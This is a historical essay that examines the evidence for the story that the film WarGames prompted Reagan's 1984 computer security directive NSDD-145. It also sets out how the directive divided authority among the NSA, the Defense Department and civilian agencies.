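# WarGames, Ronald Reagan and NSDD-145: how a film was linked to the first presidential directive on computer security

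## The Camp David screening, Reagan's question and Vessey's answer

National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which President Ronald Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, set United States policy on the security of telecommunications and "automated information systems", the directive's term for computers, word processors and similar machines. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan treats it as the first national policy on the vulnerability of computers and traces it to a Hollywood film. According to Kaplan, Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, in June 1983. A few days later, he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's senior military officer, whether something like the film's plot could happen. Vessey reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think." Parts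 of this story are well documented, but the exchange with Vessey, on which the rest depends, has the weakest support.

National Security Decision Directives (NSDDs) were the Reagan administration's written orders on national security policy, signed by the president and binding on the executive branch. The main agency involved in NSDD-145 was the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Defense Department that dates from 1952. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, which is known as signals intelligence, and protects sensitive US government communications. For much of the agency's history, according to Kaplan, the people who did these two jobs had no direct contact and worked in buildings twenty minutes' drive apart. Some managers preferred to leave security holes in computer equipment unfixed because the foreign governments they were spying on used the same equipment.

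### The film and its technical adviser

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. Matthew Broderick plays David Lightman, a high-school student who wants to try a company's unreleased computer games. His home computer dials telephone numbers in search of the company's machine but reaches a military computer that runs war simulations for NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. Lightman gets in through a back door left by the machine's designer and starts what looks like a game of nuclear war. Officers at NORAD mistake it for a Soviet attack, and the computer nearly launches real American missiles. The plot therefore contains two separate dangers, an outsider breaking into a military computer and a computer nearly starting a war by accident, and it matters which of them worried Reagan.

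The break-in used ordinary equipment. The public had no internet service in 1983, but a computer could reach another over the telephone through a modem, a device that turns data into tones and back again. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* describes Lightman's modem as a 1200-baud model with an acoustic coupler, a cradle that holds the telephone handset. A stranger did not need to know a computer's number in advance, because a program could call every number in an area, let each ring twice, and note the ones where a modem answered. Hackers called this demon dialing or war dialing. The last four digits of an American number allow 10,000 combinations, so at half a minute a call, an unattended machine could try them all in about three and a half days. The caller still had to get past any password.

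The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had been friends at Yale. They wanted the plot to be believable, and they learned about the dialing from a hacker. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* includes an interview with one of their advisers, David Scott Lewis, who did a lot of this dialing as a teenager and considers himself the main model for Lightman. Lasker and Parkes doubted that a military computer would be on the public telephone network. Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, a think tank with Air Force funding, and through RAND the two met Willis Ware, the head of its computer science department.

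Ware told them not to worry. The NORAD computer was supposed to have no connection to the outside, he said, but some officers liked to work from home at the weekend and left a port open. Anyone who dialed the right number could get in. Lasker gives much the same version in the MEL interviews, including the weekend work, so there is little reason to doubt that Ware told them this. The story is weaker evidence about NORAD itself. Kaplan credits Ware with helping to design NORAD's software, which would have put him in a position to know, but the story rests on a screenwriter's memory, decades later, of a remark in conversation.

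Ware had been making the general point since April 1967, when he presented "Security and Privacy in Computer Systems" at a computing conference. Shortly afterwards, the Defense Department's research agency began building the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet. According to Kaplan, Ware's paper argued that securing a computer that sits alone in a locked room is mostly a matter of controlling who enters. Once many people share the machine from terminals elsewhere, that control is gone, and somebody who gets into one part of the system may be able to move through the rest.

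Defense contractors were asking the Pentagon for permission to keep classified and unclassified files on the same computer, which would save a great deal of money. If they did, a spy could enter through the unprotected unclassified side and look for a way into the classified files. Stephen Lukasik, the research agency's deputy director, took the paper to Lawrence Roberts, the ARPANET's chief scientist. Roberts begged him not to impose a security requirement, arguing that getting the network to work at all was hard enough and that the Russians would need decades to build anything similar. The ARPANET went ahead without the requirement.

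### The screening

Reagan almost certainly saw the film. The Reagan Library's list of films that the Reagans watched records "War Games" at Camp David on 4 June 1983. The White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), a staff log of the president's movements, meetings and calls, lists the same title that evening, with question marks in place of the times.

Reagan's diary entry (1983) for that weekend mentions horse riding, a thunderstorm and "homework", but not *WarGames*. It also omits *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*, which the Reagans watched on the two preceding evenings. Reagan did sometimes write about a film that had disturbed him. His entry for 10 October 1983 records that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, "left me greatly depressed". The omission of *WarGames* is therefore at most slight evidence that it did not affect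 him as strongly that night.

The account of how the film reached Camp David the day after it opened comes from Lasker. His parents, the actress Jane Greer and the producer Edward Lasker, often had the Reagans to dinner when he was a boy. He told MEL that shortly before the release he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway and signalled that he would call her. The next day he telephoned her office and arranged the showing. No White House record of the call has been found, but the family friendship makes it plausible, and the later events do not depend on it.

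Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was in the room. He told MEL that when the film ended people sat quietly, waiting for somebody else to speak, until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's physician, Dr. Ruge, said it could, because he had done it himself. He meant a trick from the film in which Lightman gets a payphone to work with the pull tab of a soda can. Weinberg does not recall the president asking anything.

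Weinberg also says clearly that the question referred to a computer malfunction that nearly led to nuclear disaster. His plot summary in The Washington Times (2018) describes an Air Force computer that "goes haywire" and a clever teenager who saves the day, but doesn't mention the break-in. By this account, the possibility of an accidental launch by either side, which Reagan already feared, stayed with him. Weinberg was speaking some 35 years later, and his MEL interview came after Kaplan's book had made a very similar question famous, so the exact words deserve some caution. But he is the only eyewitness here to describe the reaction in the room, and he describes a worry about nuclear war without mentioning computer security.

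### The White House meeting

According to Kaplan, Reagan met the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, his national security staff, Vessey and sixteen members of Congress on the morning of Wednesday 8 June to discuss a new nuclear missile and the prospects for arms negotiations with the Soviet Union. At one point he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he described the plot at length, while some of the legislators raised their eyebrows or tried not to smile. Less than three months earlier, Reagan had given the "Star Wars" speech, which called for weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, and many people in Washington thought the idea was crazy. After describing the film, Reagan turned to Vessey and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to look into it.

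The White House log lists a suitable meeting. From 10:11 to 10:55 that morning, Reagan met congressional leaders of both parties to discuss the recent economic summit in Williamsburg and a revised American position in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks. The summit would explain why the treasury secretary was there. Reagan had come almost directly from a conversation about missile defense with Senator Malcolm Wallop, which fits the mood Kaplan describes. Reagan's diary entry for the day confirms the meeting and places the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the audience for the Rose Garden statement that followed, so Vessey was very probably at the White House. Neither document mentions the film or a question to Vessey. The log would not be expected to, since it gives only the subject of a meeting and lists attendees in an appendix. The omission from the diary is better evidence against the story, though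 still not strong, because Reagan recorded other details of the meeting, including that the Democratic leaders Tip O'Neill and Robert Byrd had stayed away.

The first half of the scene has older support. Lou Cannon, who covered Reagan for *The Washington Post*, wrote that within days of the screening Reagan held a closed-door briefing with some moderate members of Congress. *Wired* drew on this in its 2008 history of the film, and Movie Mom's *Wired’s 25th Anniversary Tribute to ‘Wargames’* (2008) reproduces the passage. According to Kotaku's summary of the same *Wired* article, Reagan talked about the film to congressional leaders, who asked him not to give away the ending.

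The question to Vessey seems to have been added to the story later. A discussion-board post by mahatmakanejeeves (2023), *On June 3, 1983, "WarGames" premiered*, reproduces a thread that compares Cannon's 1991 biography of Reagan with Kaplan's book, though a forum post is weak evidence of what either book contains. According to the thread, Cannon's book includes the sixteen members of Congress, the discussion of the MX missile and Reagan's eager retelling of the plot, and Kaplan added the question in 2016, 33 years after the screening.

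The date is also uncertain. On Tuesday 7 June the log lists two further meetings on arms control, one with "a select group" of members of Congress and one with a group of senators. A briefing for moderates about the MX, which needed votes in Congress, seems to fit one of these at least as well as it fits Wednesday's session with the leadership. Kaplan may have had good reason to choose 8 June, and the treasury secretary's presence supports that date, but the log alone is not enough to confirm it.

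It is even less certain what Reagan was asking. Kaplan quotes only the words "Could something like this really happen?" The next sentence, about whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers, is Kaplan's interpretation. The meeting was about nuclear arms, and Weinberg remembers Reagan as worried about accidental launches, so the quoted words could just as naturally have meant "could a computer start a war by mistake?" According to Kaplan, the Pentagon took the question to be about hacking. It may have done so because Reagan meant that, or because it had somebody on hand who could answer that version.

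### The answer

That person was Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence. He was the Pentagon's liaison with the NSA and later drafted NSDD-145. Latham had worked at the NSA and had spent part of the 1970s on signals intelligence in Europe. Kaplan writes that Vessey's staff forwarded the question to Latham, who quickly sent back the reply that Vessey carried to the president.

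Kaplan explains the reply by saying that Latham reasoned from what his own side was doing. By 1980 American agencies had penetrated deep into the communications that Soviet commanders used to track incoming missiles and send orders. They could listen, and in a war they might also have inserted false messages or shut the links down. From the tenth floor of the American embassy in Moscow, NSA equipment picked up the telephone calls that Soviet leaders made from their limousines. Some analysts at the agency concluded that the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States. When NSA technicians traced the supposedly secure telephone lines of President Jimmy Carter, Reagan's predecessor, they found that once the calls reached Maryland, they travelled over microwave links that could be intercepted. The technicians had no evidence that anyone was listening, but no particular reason to rule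 it out.

Computers shared the telephone lines, so a foreign service that could get into American telephone lines could also get into whatever the modems connected to them. Ware, who sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's, had seen this early. The reply came quickly because Latham and his colleagues had been discussing the problem for years, and he didn't need to commission a study.

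This convincingly explains why a man in Latham's job would have given that answer, but it is an argument from capability. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), an article for *The New York Times*, Kaplan phrases the thought as what "they could someday do to us", which is much weaker than a report that intruders were already inside. The explanation involves no known break-in at NORAD or any other military computer.

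It is harder to judge whether Vessey delivered the line as quoted. On Wednesday 15 June, a week after 8 June, Reagan woke up in Albuquerque, New Mexico, spoke to a convention of parents and teachers, and returned to the White House after four in the afternoon. The log lists one meeting after that, with Vice President George Bush, the secretaries of state and defense, the deputy director of the CIA and four White House aides, but not Vessey. "One week later" could easily be off by a day or two, and the National Security Council met on both 10 and 16 June. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs normally attended such meetings, so either would have given Vessey an opportunity. The log lists attendees in appendices here too, and its daily entries don't show whether he was there.

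Kaplan's wording also varies slightly. In the book, Vessey's staff pass the question to Latham, while in the article Vessey assigns it to him. Vessey says "the problem" is much worse in both versions, but Latham's answer in the article refers to "the situation". These differences are trivial in a remembered story, though they suggest that nobody was reading from a transcript. The article attributes the story to interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library, without separating what came from which. MEL's retelling takes both the question and the reply from *Dark Territory*, so it adds no independent support. The only evidence for either is therefore Kaplan's reporting more than thirty years afterwards. He is a careful journalist who says he spoke to people involved, so it is more likely than not that something of the kind took place, but his account is weak evidence for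 the exact words or for the day on which Vessey said them.

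## Whether the film caused the directive

According to Kaplan, officials in several agencies responded to Reagan's question with a long series of memos, studies and meetings, and NSDD-145 was the result fifteen months later. The interval is right, since the directive came fifteen months and nine days after the meeting of 8 June 1983. The article from New America goes further and presents *WarGames* as one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy in Washington".

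The surviving drafting papers suggest that officials would have issued a directive even without the film. The film may still have hurried or widened a revision that they were going to make anyway.

### Earlier orders and the word "first"

Presidents had been issuing orders on related subjects since at least 1976. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) quotes at length from National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 338, which President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, issued on 1 September 1976. Ford was worried that the Soviet Union was intercepting private American communications, particularly those of defense contractors. He decided to extend communications security, the protection of messages in transit, to contractors who handled classified or sensitive information. In areas with a confirmed threat, classified traffic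 was to move from microwave links to secure cable. Ford also told the Defense Department and the NSA to help prepare a plan that would eventually give every user of the public telephone system a reasonable expectation of privacy.

President Carter's directive PD/NSC-24 followed on 16 November 1977 and divided the work between two departments. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, an undated table of objections to a draft of the new directive, shows the division. Under Carter's directive, the secretary of defense was responsible for protecting national security information, and the secretary of commerce for other unclassified government information and for the private sector. Heads of departments could organise their own communications security as they saw fit.

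The first change in the CIA's table is that the new directive would cover "all automated systems including word processors". The earlier orders were about telecommunications, and NSDD-145 added the computers at either end of the line. The description of NSDD-145 on the Barnes & Noble page for Kaplan's book, "the first presidential directive on computer security", therefore seems fair.

Kaplan's phrase, "the first national policy on reducing the vulnerability of computers", is too broad. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had issued instructions on the security of federal computers in 1978, as a supplement to its Circular A-71. The people who drafted NSDD-145 knew about these instructions, because an early draft required the OMB to bring that supplement into line with the new policy. The instructions were still a policy, although agencies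 may not have taken them very seriously. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), a subcommittee report, criticized the OMB for neither following up nor overseeing the risk assessments that its own procedures required.

Kaplan also writes that this was the first time a president or a White House directive discussed what people later called "cyber warfare". This claim is harder to test because the term is so loose. If it includes foreign spies exploiting American electronic systems, Ford's order had discussed it eight years earlier.

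The government had also long known that an intruder could take over a computer remotely. The NSA's *American Cryptology Book IV*, an internal history, traces the agency's interest to a 1965 conference of computer companies, after which Willis Ware telephoned the NSA's director to warn that a difficult new issue was coming. Many people at the agency wanted nothing to do with the issue. In 1969 its deputy director, Louis Tordella, accepted a "moral responsibility" to help other intelligence organisations but nobody else.

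Three years later, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) asked for a security check of databases it had designed for users with different levels of clearance. The testers broke in so thoroughly that someone at a remote terminal took control of the whole system. The test gave a fairly direct answer to the question Reagan is supposed to have asked eleven years later, "could someone break into our most sensitive computers?"

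Even then, little happened for the rest of the decade. The NSA asked for 67 computer security posts in its 1975 budget and didn't get them. Eventually Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA, persuaded the agency's director, Bobby Inman, that it should do more. This led to the Department of Defense Computer Security Center, which opened with a small staff on 1 January 1981, nearly three weeks before Reagan took office. Kaplan includes this background and writes that the question was already very old for the people who drafted NSDD-145.

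### The drafting papers

The best evidence on how the directive began is a CIA routing sheet, a cover note for passing papers around the agency, dated 7 September 1983. A CIA communications official wrote the note to warn the agency's deputy director, John McMahon, about a White House project. It accompanies an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983).

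Ken deGraffenreid, a member of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small working group to rewrite PD/NSC-24. It first met on 29 August, and its members received an NSA draft. They met again on 6 September and received the attached draft. The official told McMahon that adding automated information systems "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and that the NSA's role was controversial.

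These dates fit Kaplan's sequence. The group met less than twelve weeks after the White House meeting, about as long as one might expect a presidential question to take to produce a committee. Donald Latham, who by Kaplan's account supplied Vessey's answer, is another possible link. The working group came from the staff of the National Communications Security Committee, an interagency body under PD/NSC-24. In a table of comments from the following February, the CIA (1984) noted that the holder of Latham's post chaired that committee. The CIA official named deGraffenreid as the convener and the NSA as the source of the draft, but Latham, whom Kaplan credits with drafting the directive, could well have been supervising from the Pentagon.

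This is the most suggestive connection in the papers. Latham was in a good position to turn the president's question into a directive, but he was already responsible for communications security policy, so he had reason to revise PD/NSC-24 whether or not Reagan had seen WarGames.

The CIA official described the work as a revision of existing policy and did not mention the film, Vessey or a request from the president. That omission is only moderate evidence against Kaplan's account, because a routing sheet has room for only a few sentences and the official may not have known why deGraffenreid had called the meeting. But the note was meant to get a busy deputy director's attention, and mentioning a request from the president would have been a good way to do that.

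The official wanted to avoid repeating a different precedent, NSDD-97, which the White House had recently issued without adequately consulting the affected agencies. The CIA's catalogue dates its copy of the White House's *National Security Decision Directive-97 (NSDD-97), National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983) to 13 June 1983, five days after the meeting at which Reagan is said to have questioned Vessey. Drafting a directive usually takes much longer, so the administration was almost certainly reworking telecommunications policy before *WarGames* opened. A revision of PD/NSC-24 would have been a natural next step.

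The draft's history over the winter is harder to reconcile with Kaplan's account. Papers from the CIA (1983), dated from December 1983 to February 1984, show that McMahon successfully objected to including computers, and the NSA's side produced a version that dealt only with communications security. On 6 February 1984, CIA officials learned that the NSA had written another draft, containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version". The official who recorded this noted that the draft was signed by "someone at the National Security Council named Poindexter", referring to John Poindexter, then a deputy to the national security adviser.

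So for part of the winter, the directive did not cover computer security. If its purpose had been to address the president's worry about break-ins, computers would have been the whole point, and John McMahon, the deputy director of the CIA, should have found it very difficult to remove them. McMahon may have objected more to the NSA's control over computers than to the subject itself, and Poindexter's signature may show that the White House insisted on their return. But a president's personal interest would have made the most difference at this stage, and nobody in these papers appeals to it.

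The CIA's comments of 7 February are about authority and money. The reviewers asked whether one agency could manage security for every government computer, and whether a military agency could properly protect private information. They wanted to remove the designation of the NSA's director as National Manager, the official who would run the program from day to day. They also complained that the directive had "strayed far afield" of its original objectives. Their example was a committee that, under PD/NSC-24, could stop the Soviet Union and other Communist countries from buying or leasing property that threatened American telecommunications, but would only give advice under the new version. This suggests that the people revising the policy had been worrying about foreign buildings used as listening posts, a very different threat from the film's teenager with a modem.

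The argument continued into the spring, as a CIA memorandum (1984) on a "Final" draft of 3 April shows. Lieutenant General James Williams, the director of the DIA, had urged the secretary of defense not to agree to the draft. CIA officials objected that the policy would "initially" focus on telecommunications and left "completely open to the imagination" what would happen once attention shifted to computers. Agencies had until 16 April to reply to the National Security Council, and Reagan signed the directive five months later.

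Of the drafts, the White House's later, undated *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* came closest to the film. It proposed starting with computers connected to telecommunications systems, and the White House kept that priority in the signed text. Somebody like David Lightman could reach these machines by telephone, but Ware had been warning about them since 1967. The draft described the danger as coming mainly from foreign intelligence services and added that terrorists and criminals could use the same technology. It did not mention amateur hackers or an accidental war.

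None of these papers connects the film to the directive. Evidence of a connection would most likely be in the National Security Council's file on NSDD-145, but the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Executive Secretariat, NSC*, a finding aid last modified in January 2025, lists that file and the one on NSDD-97 as closed. Files of this kind often contain drafts and background memos, so a note citing the president's question could still turn up. Kaplan used documents from the library, but probably not the file on NSDD-145. The memos and studies in his causal chain may well have existed, but outsiders cannot yet check what prompted them.

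### The NSA, Soviet interception and the 414s

One rival explanation is that the NSA sought and obtained the directive for itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, quotes a memo by Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director, on its *Computer Security Act of 1987* page. Brooks wrote that "In 1984 NSA engineered a National Security Decision Directive" through the Reagan administration. According to him, the directive made the agency's director responsible for the security of all US information systems and removed the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department's standards body, from that role.

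Brooks was writing after the event, and EPIC had campaigned against the NSA's role, so it had good reason to pick out this sentence. But an NSA official had little to gain from inventing such an admission in an internal memo. The admission also agrees with the CIA papers, in which the NSA supplied the draft for the working group's first meeting and then restored the provisions the CIA had removed.

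According to the NSA's internal history, the agency had its own motive for seeking a new policy. The Carter administration had argued over which agency should control communications security policy, and Inman, expecting Carter to favour the Commerce Department, stalled in the hope of a better decision from the Reagan administration. In 1983 Walter Deeley took over the NSA's communications security organisation and was appalled by what he found. He later told a congressional committee that he would rank the United States "in the top half of the Third World countries" at protecting its communications. He also complained of having "no charter to effect change". National policy was one of the first things he fought over. His arrival helps to explain why the revision came in 1983. The timing would otherwise be one of the better arguments for the film's influence.

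The same history attributes the directive to an administration that was inclined to give the problem to the Defense Department anyway, and to deGraffenreid and other White House staff who "pushed hard for NSA involvement". It lists several things that strengthened their case, including Soviet interception of domestic communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy and fear that somebody would break into American computers. *WarGames* is not on the list. The list is not entirely reliable, because it also includes the exposure of John Walker's spy ring. Walker had sold American code keys to the Soviet Union since 1968, but he was not arrested until May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. The historian seems to have listed the security worries of the period without checking the date of each one.

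Soviet interception is still a strong candidate explanation for the directive. It was the reason for Ford's order in 1976, and foreign intelligence remained the main threat in the 1984 drafts. It explains why the White House wanted a tougher telecommunications policy, but not by itself why the policy had to include computers. The NSA's ambitions and its new computer security center seem more important to that decision.

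Real hackers also made news that summer. The 414s, a group of young people in Milwaukee who named themselves after the local telephone area code, used home computers and modems to enter a number of systems. One was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the government designs nuclear weapons. The case reached the national press in the weeks before deGraffenreid's group met, and it gave officials a real example of what the film had shown. The drafting papers contain no reference to the 414s either, which makes the lack of any reference to the film slightly weaker evidence that it had no influence. Officials writing about Soviet spies may have thought that teenagers, real or fictional, did not belong in a presidential directive.

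Michael Warner's *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (2015) also supports a gradual explanation. Warner follows White House, congressional and Defense Department documents from 1965 to 2003. He finds that officials first recognised the problem, especially for the Defense Department, and later assigned responsibilities and built up capabilities. NSDD-145 fits easily into that progression as an attempt to assign responsibility. A film could have affected the directive's timing, but the progression Warner describes does not depend on one.

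### Reagan's use of fiction

Mark Weinberg, the press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that the idea that films changed the president's policies was "just not true", and that Reagan watched films to be entertained. Weinberg was talking about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, on which Reagan had settled views long before, although people sometimes take his remark as a denial of the whole *WarGames* story. He was not talking about computer security, on which Reagan probably had no settled view for a film to change. Weinberg also concedes that *WarGames* "weighed on the president's mind a bit".

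Other evidence suggests that Weinberg underrates fiction. In the doctoral dissertation *The Good Guys Win*, Griffin (2018) argues that stories were essential in forming Reagan's view of the world. In Griffin's account, westerns, science fiction and Tom Clancy's thrillers gave Reagan "synthetic experiences" that helped him make sense of information and picture the near future. If Griffin is right, it would have been in character for Reagan to take a film about a computer seriously enough to ask a general about it.

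Griffin also discusses the memoir of David Stockman, Reagan's first budget director, which describes cabinet members using films and comic strips to sway the president toward their own agendas. Officials who already wanted a directive may have used Reagan's interest in *WarGames* to get one, a possibility that Kaplan's account does not rule out. In that case, the film would have helped the directive along without being the reason for it. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it fits the drafting papers better than an account in which Reagan's question started the process.

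### The film in Congress

The film's influence on Congress is easier to establish, because it took place in public. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer formerly at New America, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from *WarGames* at key hearings and that the film was described as a realistic picture of the threat. In 1984 Congress included the first federal anti-hacking provisions in a large crime bill. They were the forerunners of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law against hacking. Bankston is an enthusiast for the film and was speaking decades later, but readers can check his account against the published hearings.

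Showing a clip from the film does not prove that it changed anyone's vote. By the autumn of 1983 members of Congress also had the 414s to talk about, and some of them were wary of the popular picture of hackers. After three days of hearings that September and October under Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, the House Committee on Science and Technology found that the media concentrated on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. The committee called on the administration to develop national policies for protecting critical systems. It published its report in April 1984, the same month the White House was collecting comments on its "Final" draft.

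David Kirby, who studies the use of scientists as film consultants, calls this kind of influence the "WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that he took the idea from the film theorist Joel Black, who had cited *WarGames* as an example of filmmakers scaring people into action. In Kirby's version, scientists advise on a film because they hope a frightening story will win public, political or financial support for their cause. He compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, who shows a terrible future that can still be prevented. His examples include *Contagion*, on which the epidemiologist Ian Lipkin advised, and the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, whose advisers wanted people to stop laughing at the idea of an impact.

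*WarGames* is a slightly awkward example of the effect named after it. Ware had been trying to draw attention to computer security for years, but the screenwriters approached him, and there is no sign that he saw their film as a way to influence Washington. The Defense Department had opened its Computer Security Center more than two years before the film's release, so Bankston goes too far in arguing that the department ignored Ware's warnings until they reached it through Reagan. Kirby's idea fits Congress better, because many members had probably never heard of Ware, and a few minutes of film could show them how a stranger might dial into a government computer.

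## What NSDD-145 ordered

The directive described a broader threat than a stranger dialing into a government computer. In the opening paragraphs of the signed text, the White House argued that telephone networks and computers were merging, and that both were "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation". As in the 1984 drafts, the main threat came from foreign nations, which already made extensive use of technology for exploiting such systems. In the chapter reproduced by Barnes & Noble, Kaplan takes this to mean that hostile intelligence agencies were already "extensively" hacking into the new devices. This slightly overstates the claim, because the drafters' word "exploit" covered listening to telephone calls as well as getting into computers.

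NSDD-145 also argued that unclassified information can reveal secrets when enough of it is collected. In a hypothetical case, one delivery record for an air base reveals very little, but a year of them might show which aircraft are about to arrive. This was the main reason for extending the directive to unclassified information.

The drafters used "security" to mean mostly technical measures: encryption, protected transmission, computer security, and shielding against the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off. In *Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, Reed (1985) told a House subcommittee that the directive did not specifically cover training or the reporting of computer abuse, both of which the subcommittee had asked for in 1984. These gaps are surprising if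 *WarGames* inspired the directive. Training, for example, is a fairly obvious remedy for the open port that Willis Ware described at NORAD.

### Three levels of protection

Reagan set different rules for three kinds of system. Agencies had to secure classified systems by whatever means were necessary. They also had to protect systems holding other sensitive government information if its loss "could adversely affect the national security interest", but only in proportion to the threat and the likely damage. For private systems with information of similar importance, the government would "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" the owners.

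The middle level caused the most trouble because the drafters defined neither "sensitive" nor "national security interest". Reed warned that a broad reading could cover a lot of civilian work. His examples were the Department of Transportation's information on hazardous materials, the Federal Aviation Administration's on flight safety and the Federal Reserve's on monetary policy.

### The four offices

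The Systems Security Steering Group was the top body under NSDD-145. The president's national security adviser chaired it, and the other members were the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense, the attorney general, the budget director and the director of central intelligence. The group oversaw the directive, reviewed the security of the government's systems, and reported to the president through the National Security Council.

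The National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) worked under the Steering Group and wrote the operating policies that agencies had to follow. Donald Latham chaired it by virtue of his post at the Pentagon. Reed counted 22 members, ten of them from the Defense Department. No other department had more than two. The committee had separate subcommittees for telecommunications and computers, which were supposed to coordinate without letting slow progress in one field hold up the other.

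NSDD-145 made the secretary of defense the Executive Agent, who put the committee's policies into effect under his own signature. He already had this role for communications security, and Reagan extended it to computers. He could approve minimum security standards and buy security equipment for other departments and, where appropriate, for contractors and foreign governments.

The director of the NSA became the National Manager, who answered to the secretary of defense and exercised most of these powers in the secretary's name. The National Manager could examine government systems for weaknesses, run a technical center to certify their security, and ask agency heads for information. The National Manager also reviewed security budgets each year. For telecommunications, the NSA could propose alternatives to an agency's planned spending, but for computers it reviewed only the aggregated plans.

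### Standards and the secretariat

The National Manager's most important power was to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" for the security of telecommunications and computers. By withholding approval, the National Manager could influence what other agencies bought and built without giving them orders. The preceding clause limited the NSA's research role to "national security information", but the clause on standards had no such limit.

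CIA reviewers who commented on a draft in February 1984 wrote that it would require the entire government to use standards and equipment specified by the NSA's director. The NSA had been one of ten equal members of the equivalent committee under PD/NSC-24, but the reviewers expected it to have "a predominant role" under the new directive.

The NSA also staffed the permanent secretariat of the NTISSC, and its director was executive secretary to the Steering Group. These roles gave the agency a part in preparing policies as well as in voting on them and carrying them out. CIA's *National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) Representation* (1984) contains a letter of 5 October that shows the secretariat starting work. The letter asked the director of central intelligence to name a representative and enclosed proposed operating procedures, which the committee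 was to adopt at its first meeting, at the Pentagon on 8 November. He had two weeks to send comments and agenda suggestions to the executive secretary, whose address was the NSA at Fort Meade. Collecting comments and agenda items for 22 busy officials can give an office a lot of influence over what they discuss.

Section 9 of the directive had the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) continue issuing computer standards for civilian agencies, but the Steering Group had to approve any security standards it issued. Standards for telecommunications security came from another office and needed only the National Manager's approval. On paper, then, the NBS answered to a group made up mostly of cabinet officers, not to the NSA.

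It is unclear how this fitted with the NSA's power to approve "all standards". Most likely the NSA would review a computer standard first, and the Steering Group, whose executive secretary was the NSA's director, would make the final decision. Socolar (1985), in *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985*, also testifying for the GAO, concluded that the new structure had "ultimate control" over the security work of the NBS and the other civilian agencies with a leading role in security.

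### The limits in section 10

Section 10 limited the directive in four ways. The director of central intelligence kept all his existing powers, including responsibility for countermeasures against bugging. Existing laws and orders on privacy, financial management and fraud remained in force. The directive was not meant to add new reviews when agencies bought computers. The NTISSC, the secretary of defense and the director of the NSA could not examine another agency's facilities without its head's approval, or collect information about its operations for purposes outside the directive.

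The limit on examining facilities was the most useful one to a civilian agency, but it did not stop the NSA from monitoring official telecommunications, which it could do without entering a building. The NSA had to obey the law and notify the head of the agency concerned, but it did not need permission. The White House draft of September 1983 made this clearer by ending its version of the limit with a sentence that preserved the NSA's power to monitor.

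CIA officials doubted that an agency could keep the NSA out in practice. They complained that an agreement to connect the two agencies' secure telephone systems had taken several extra years because the NSA insisted on the right to inspect the CIA's equipment and would not accept the CIA director's certification alone. A small civilian department that needed something from the NSA would presumably have found it even harder to resist.

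### A worked example

Suppose the Department of Transportation keeps an unclassified database of hazardous shipments, which its inspectors around the country reach by telephone line. Because the database is connected to a network, it is among the systems the drafters wanted to deal with first.

The department would first ask whether the database was sensitive, but the directive did not clearly assign that decision to anyone. The Steering Group could identify categories of sensitive information outside the government, and the NTISSC could identify the private systems that handled it, but no matching clause covered the government's own information. The secretary of transportation was responsible for the department's security, so would probably decide first, subject to any policy from the NTISSC. The Steering Group did not approve a general policy, the *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but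 Unclassified Information*, until 1986. Meanwhile, the NSA could argue that the information was sensitive when collected, because a full list of explosives shipments might show where the armed forces store them, even if a single shipment is no secret.

If the database is sensitive, the NTISSC, on which Transportation has one vote, writes the policy. The secretary of defense issues minimum standards, the NSA approves the techniques and equipment, and the NBS may publish a standard that the Steering Group has approved. Because protection only has to be proportionate, the department could argue that passwords and locked rooms are enough, though it might well lose. Socolar testified that the Defense Department treated cost as "a decidedly secondary factor", while the NBS treated it as a primary one. He thought that with Defense in the lead, the government could easily spend too much on protecting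 unclassified information.

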